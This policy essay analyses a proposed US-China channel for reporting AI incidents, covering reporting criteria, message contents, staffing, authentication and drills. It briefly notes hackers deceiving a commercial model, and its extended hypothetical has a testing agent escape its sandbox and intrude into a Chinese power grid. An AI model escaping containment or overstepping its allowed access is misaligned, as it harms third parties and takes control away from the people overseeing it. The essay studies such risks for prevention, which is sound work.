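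The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for AI inside nuclear command, where old equipment slows any change. Slow adoption may also encourage delay because, as Perry World House acknowledges, governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new. The argument is weaker for cyber units, which can adopt a new model without replacing satellites or retraining missile crews. The hackers who misused Claude in 2025 needed only a commercial model and a way to deceive it. Governments probably have years to agree on rules for AI in warning systems but may have very little time to agree on rules for the agents that could attack those systems.

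## How an AI incident channel would have to work

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, though they have not agreed on limits for AI cyberattacks. The channel would be most useful in the hours after an AI agent enters the wrong network by mistake. The victim's government would be deciding whether it was under attack, while the explanation might be in the records of a company in the other country.

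### What officials had settled by mid-November

American officials changed their aims during 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state groups, and expected talks on it to begin within four to eight weeks. By September he was proposing alerts about AI incidents instead. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks on the proposal had left out chip export controls.

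Keeping the issue of chips separate may protect the channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS, describes an American worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh think the best safeguard is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally. They see signs of such fear in China, where the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". Still, a government that fears an AI disaster at home may not want to discuss it with a rival.

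Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents should be reported or what either side should do after an alert. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit two days later focused on human control of military AI and do not appear to answer these questions.

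Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such gaps mean one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article, he cited the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but said the United States and China still lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A duty officer who has never seen an AI alert might take it for an admission of guilt or a threat.

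The Moscow-Washington hotline had no list of reportable events, and President Johnson still used it to explain American movements around the USS Liberty. But leaders rarely used the hotline, whereas AI companies run so many agents that small breaches may be common. Somebody has to decide which breaches warrant alerting a foreign government.

Karson and Koh would count an event as an incident if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would exclude trivial breaches, but it might also exclude an agent that enters a warning network without damaging anything. A second test could cover this case by including any event that the other government might reasonably mistake for an attack. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow used a similar test, requiring each side to notify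 the other of interference with warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that searches for flaws in software. The agent escapes its test network and follows a supplier's connection into a power company in eastern China. The table gives an invented timetable of what happens next.

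| Hours after entry | The company | The US government | The Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has a record of every command, but nobody is reading it | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
| 6 | Notices that the agent has left the test network, and stops it | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
| 9 | Learns that the machines belong to a Chinese power company | Knows nothing | Hears that a control server has failed |
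| 14 | Reports the incident to Washington | Has the company's account | Has found foreign software on the server |
| 18 | Is still working out why the agent left | Has questioned its own agencies, and sends a first message | Receives the message |

The company knows first because it has the agent's records. Discovery within six hours is fairly quick compared with the two months it took in the Philadelphia police case.

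Missile notices avoid this delay because the government that sends the notice also controls the missile. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers this difference the main weakness of using the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Washington only encourages AI companies to give it access to their models, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported themselves. In the example, the company's lawyers might spend the five hours before it calls Washington debating whether it is required to call.

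Washington then needs time to find out whether one of its own agencies was involved. An intelligence service might have used the same model, or might already have hidden access to the same power company. The officials who write the message can report only what those agencies tell them.

Most of the eighteen hours pass before anyone in Washington has anything to send, so a faster line would save little time. If the agent had used an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer, perhaps no company would have records. Washington could then say only that it knew of no American involvement.

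The same accident in the other direction could be more dangerous. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. One failed server would not come close to having strategic effects, but American officials might not know at first whether other servers had failed too.

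### What the first message could contain

Baptista and Chen report that Jiang proposes that a government be able to tell its rival that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two governments would need to agree on what these terms mean. "Accidental" could mean that an agent went beyond a legitimate task, and "unauthorised" that someone ran the operation without permission or after hijacking the agent.

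In the example, "under investigation" would be the honest choice at hour 18. The company did not intend the intrusion but has not yet ruled out that an outsider took over its agent. If Washington called it an accident and had to correct itself a day later, Beijing would have less reason to believe the next message.

The first message could also give:

- when the agent entered the network and when the company stopped it
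- the province and the kind of system affected
- how Chinese engineers can recognise the agent's software
- whether anything it left behind could still run
- which American agencies have denied ordering the operation
- when the next message will come, and which engineer can answer questions before then

Washington could leave out the model's design and anything about its own spying. The flaw the agent used is harder to handle, because Chinese engineers need to know about it to keep others out, but American power companies may have the same flaw and no patch yet. Washington might at first describe only the affected product, then give details of the flaw once a patch is ready.

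Karson and Koh suggest building a standard template from existing work, such as the AI incident reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to Al-Sayed, short, formatted notices could also force governments to think through technical and organisational questions before a crisis.

Chinese duty staff could confirm within minutes that they had received the message and say when to expect an answer. They would then have to pass the message to the power company's engineers and to the officers who might advise retaliation. In 1995, Norway notified Russia of a rocket launch, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews who needed it. In a fuller reply, China could say whether the damage was continuing and ask for specific records.

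Bessent described only notices sent by the government whose model was involved. China's engineers found foreign software four hours before Washington sent its message, so Beijing also needs a way to ask whether the United States knows anything. Washington might first learn of the incident from that question.

### Civilian staff or a military hotline

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. In one option they describe, the State Department would run the American side with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the leading AI regulator, which has technical staff and is close to senior leaders.

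These offices would suit the power grid example, in which a company made the mistake. They would work less well if a military cyber unit had lost control of an agent, since that unit would be unlikely to share its records with a civilian regulator. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which might fit into the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries plan to conclude.

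Karson and Koh would also keep attribution out of their channel and have reports of clearly hostile acts by governments sent elsewhere. This would help keep accusations from filling the channel. But calling an intrusion accidental already implies something about who was responsible, and the victim cannot tell at first whether it was hostile. That is what Beijing most wants to know, and a channel limited to technical facts would leave it out.

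The two governments could have both lines and require the staff of each to pass urgent messages to the other line. The United States has a precedent for a mixed office in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest a similar AI centre with a deputy from CAISI. Adding a military officer would be a small change and would give the centre someone who could reach a cyber unit at night.

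### What a reassuring message is worth

The earlier example of a failed warning system can show how much a message might help. The links to the warning sensors failed on 248 tense days. The rival was preparing a strike on 50 of those days and was innocent on the other 198, so after a failure the president put the chance of an attack at about 20%.

Suppose the president asks the rival about the failure, and that an innocent rival would send a convincing reassurance 90% of the time and an attacker 30% of the time. Reassurance would then arrive in about 178 of the 198 innocent cases and 15 of the 50 dangerous ones, so receiving it would lower the estimated chance of an attack from about 20% to about 8%. If attackers also sent it 90% of the time, it would arrive in 45 of the dangerous cases, and the estimate would stay at about 20%.

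The next table adds the crisis example, in which the failure raised the president's estimate of the chance of a strike from 10% to about 74%. In every case, innocent rivals send the message 90% of the time.

| Attackers who send a convincing reassurance | Estimate on the tense day (20% before the message) | Estimate in the crisis (74% before the message) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 20% | About 74% |
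| 30% | About 8% | About 48% |
| 5% | About 1% | About 13% |

In the crisis, the president would still face roughly even odds of an attack after receiving a message that 30% of attackers could send. A message would help substantially only if very few attackers were willing or able to send it.

With a channel in place, silence also becomes evidence. If innocent rivals usually reply and attackers usually do not, no message arrives in about 20 innocent cases and 35 dangerous ones, so silence would raise the president's estimate from 20% to about 64%. Suppose instead that innocent rivals send a message in time only 30% of the time, because their staff must wait for permission, and attackers only 10%. A message is still equally strong evidence of innocence, since innocent rivals remain three times as likely to send one, but silence raises the estimate only to about 25%. Misjudging how quickly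 a rival normally replies could therefore be dangerous. An American president who expected Chinese officials to reply as quickly as Soviet hotline operators would be far too alarmed by their silence.

### Making a message hard to fake

A false message could come from an impostor or from the rival government itself. Impostors are easier to stop. Each office can sign its messages with a secret digital key so that the other can check where they came from, and staff can confirm an important message over a second route. They should not rely on recognising a voice, because AI can imitate one.

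The line also has to survive the incident. Murphy (2026), in *Lost Signals*, asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines built after the Cuban missile crisis when they need them most. An AI agent that disrupted telephone or satellite networks might also cut the line, and the rival would hear nothing. Hourly test messages, as on the old hotline, would show both sides when the line had failed. The line should also share as little equipment as possible with the networks an incident might damage.

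Digital signatures don't stop a government from lying. A bare statement that an intrusion was an accident proves little, because a government that attacked on purpose could say the same. A message is more convincing if the victim can check it. If Washington gives the time the agent entered and the signs of its presence, Chinese engineers can compare them with their own records. An attacker could also supply true details, but the engineers could then use them to remove the software the attacker needed.

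The attacker might disclose one intrusion and hide nine others, so Beijing would learn more from a full list of the machines the agent had accessed. It would learn most from evidence independent of the message, such as American bombers keeping to their normal routine. Records of the agent's orders, sealed before the operation, could also help.

Governments can also build a record of honesty. If Washington reports several minor incidents that Beijing would not otherwise have discovered, and each report proves accurate, Beijing has some reason to believe the next one. But an attacker could tell the truth about small incidents for years to make a lie about a large one believable, so such a record should count for less in a severe crisis.

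### Tests, drills and reporting duties

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. He warns that distrust could hinder even this. Such exchanges would help in an emergency, because engineers who had already compared incident reports could understand each other's. They would not settle LaRoche's question of when to send a report, but a list of severity levels would be a sensible subject for an early exchange.

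The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could take several forms:

1. Each side explains the tests that its developers already publish.
2. Both sides run the same test on their own models and compare the results.
3. One side lets the other test its models directly.

Explaining published tests would reveal little. Direct access would give away much more and is unlikely soon.

What a test measures also affects whether it should be shared. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid amounts to instructions for doing so, and neither government should hand it over. A test of whether an agent stops when it reaches a forbidden system is safer to share, and it addresses the cause of the imagined incident. If developers in both countries used a good version of it, fewer agents would enter such systems. The test would not help much after an incident, since an agent that had passed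 it could still have misbehaved.

Joint drills would help more with an actual incident. The two sides could send a mock notice at an inconvenient hour and measure how long it takes to reach a grid engineer and a military commander. Chinese staff on the existing defence line have stalled on sensitive subjects, so a useful drill would include an awkward message, such as a report that a Chinese AI agent had damaged an American server. This would test whether staff could reply without waiting for their leaders.

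Governments could set up permanent contact points immediately and at little cost. Each would name a few engineers and officials, with substitutes for nights and holidays. Even American officials who reject global governance of AI could accept this, because sharing contact details would not impose rules on companies.

Requiring companies to report incidents would probably shorten the delay most, because a government cannot warn its rival about an incident it has not heard about. Companies have reported some incidents voluntarily, and a channel could pass those reports on, so Al-Sayed goes a little too far in calling the nuclear model pointless for AI without state regulation of companies and a way to hold them accountable. But companies are least likely to report voluntarily when an incident is embarrassing or expensive, which may be when the other government most needs to know.

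A reporting duty would need a short deadline for cross-border incidents. Reports filed several days later could help regulators learn from mistakes but would come too late for a president with an hour to decide. Companies could give a brief warning first and explain later, as the two governments would. Companies might report more readily if an early warning did not count as an admission of liability, although the law should still let victims seek compensation. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature before opening the channel might take too long.

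### Silence, exposed weaknesses and machine speed

An AI notice can be useful even without an answer. This matters because the most obvious reason to doubt the channel is that China refused to take American calls during the balloon incident of 2023. If an American agent has strayed, Washington can tell China how to recognise the agent's software, and Chinese engineers can use that information while their leaders are still discussing what to say.

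Leaders could approve a few standard replies beforehand, such as "received" or "under investigation", so that a junior officer could send one without deciding national policy. This would help less if Chinese leaders were staying silent on purpose, to show anger or keep Washington uncertain.

Both sides would also worry about exposing weaknesses. A government that asks about a failed warning link tells its rival that the link has failed, and a government that admits its agent entered a network may prompt defenders to search for its other software there. Intelligence agencies would have good reason to argue for delay or for a vaguer message, but a vaguer message is harder for the victim to check. Governments can limit what they reveal by naming a region and type of system first and giving more detail only if asked. They would still have to reveal something, because any attacker could send a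 message that reveals nothing.

The speed of automated systems is a harder problem. Jiang imagines a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. People could not type a message fast enough to interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds.

AI programs might damage each other's networks within a minute, but under existing promises people would still decide whether to launch missiles. A message that arrived ten minutes later could reach them in time to influence that decision, if the sender had noticed the exchange and already had permission to send it.

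Governments might also let machines send the warnings. An automatic warning would be safer if it stopped only the sender's own agents. If it made the recipient's defensive software stand down, an attacker could disable that software by forging a warning, and a government could do the same by sending a false one. Each country could also restrict its defensive AI to closing connections and isolating machines on its own networks, so that an automatic response never reached the other's.
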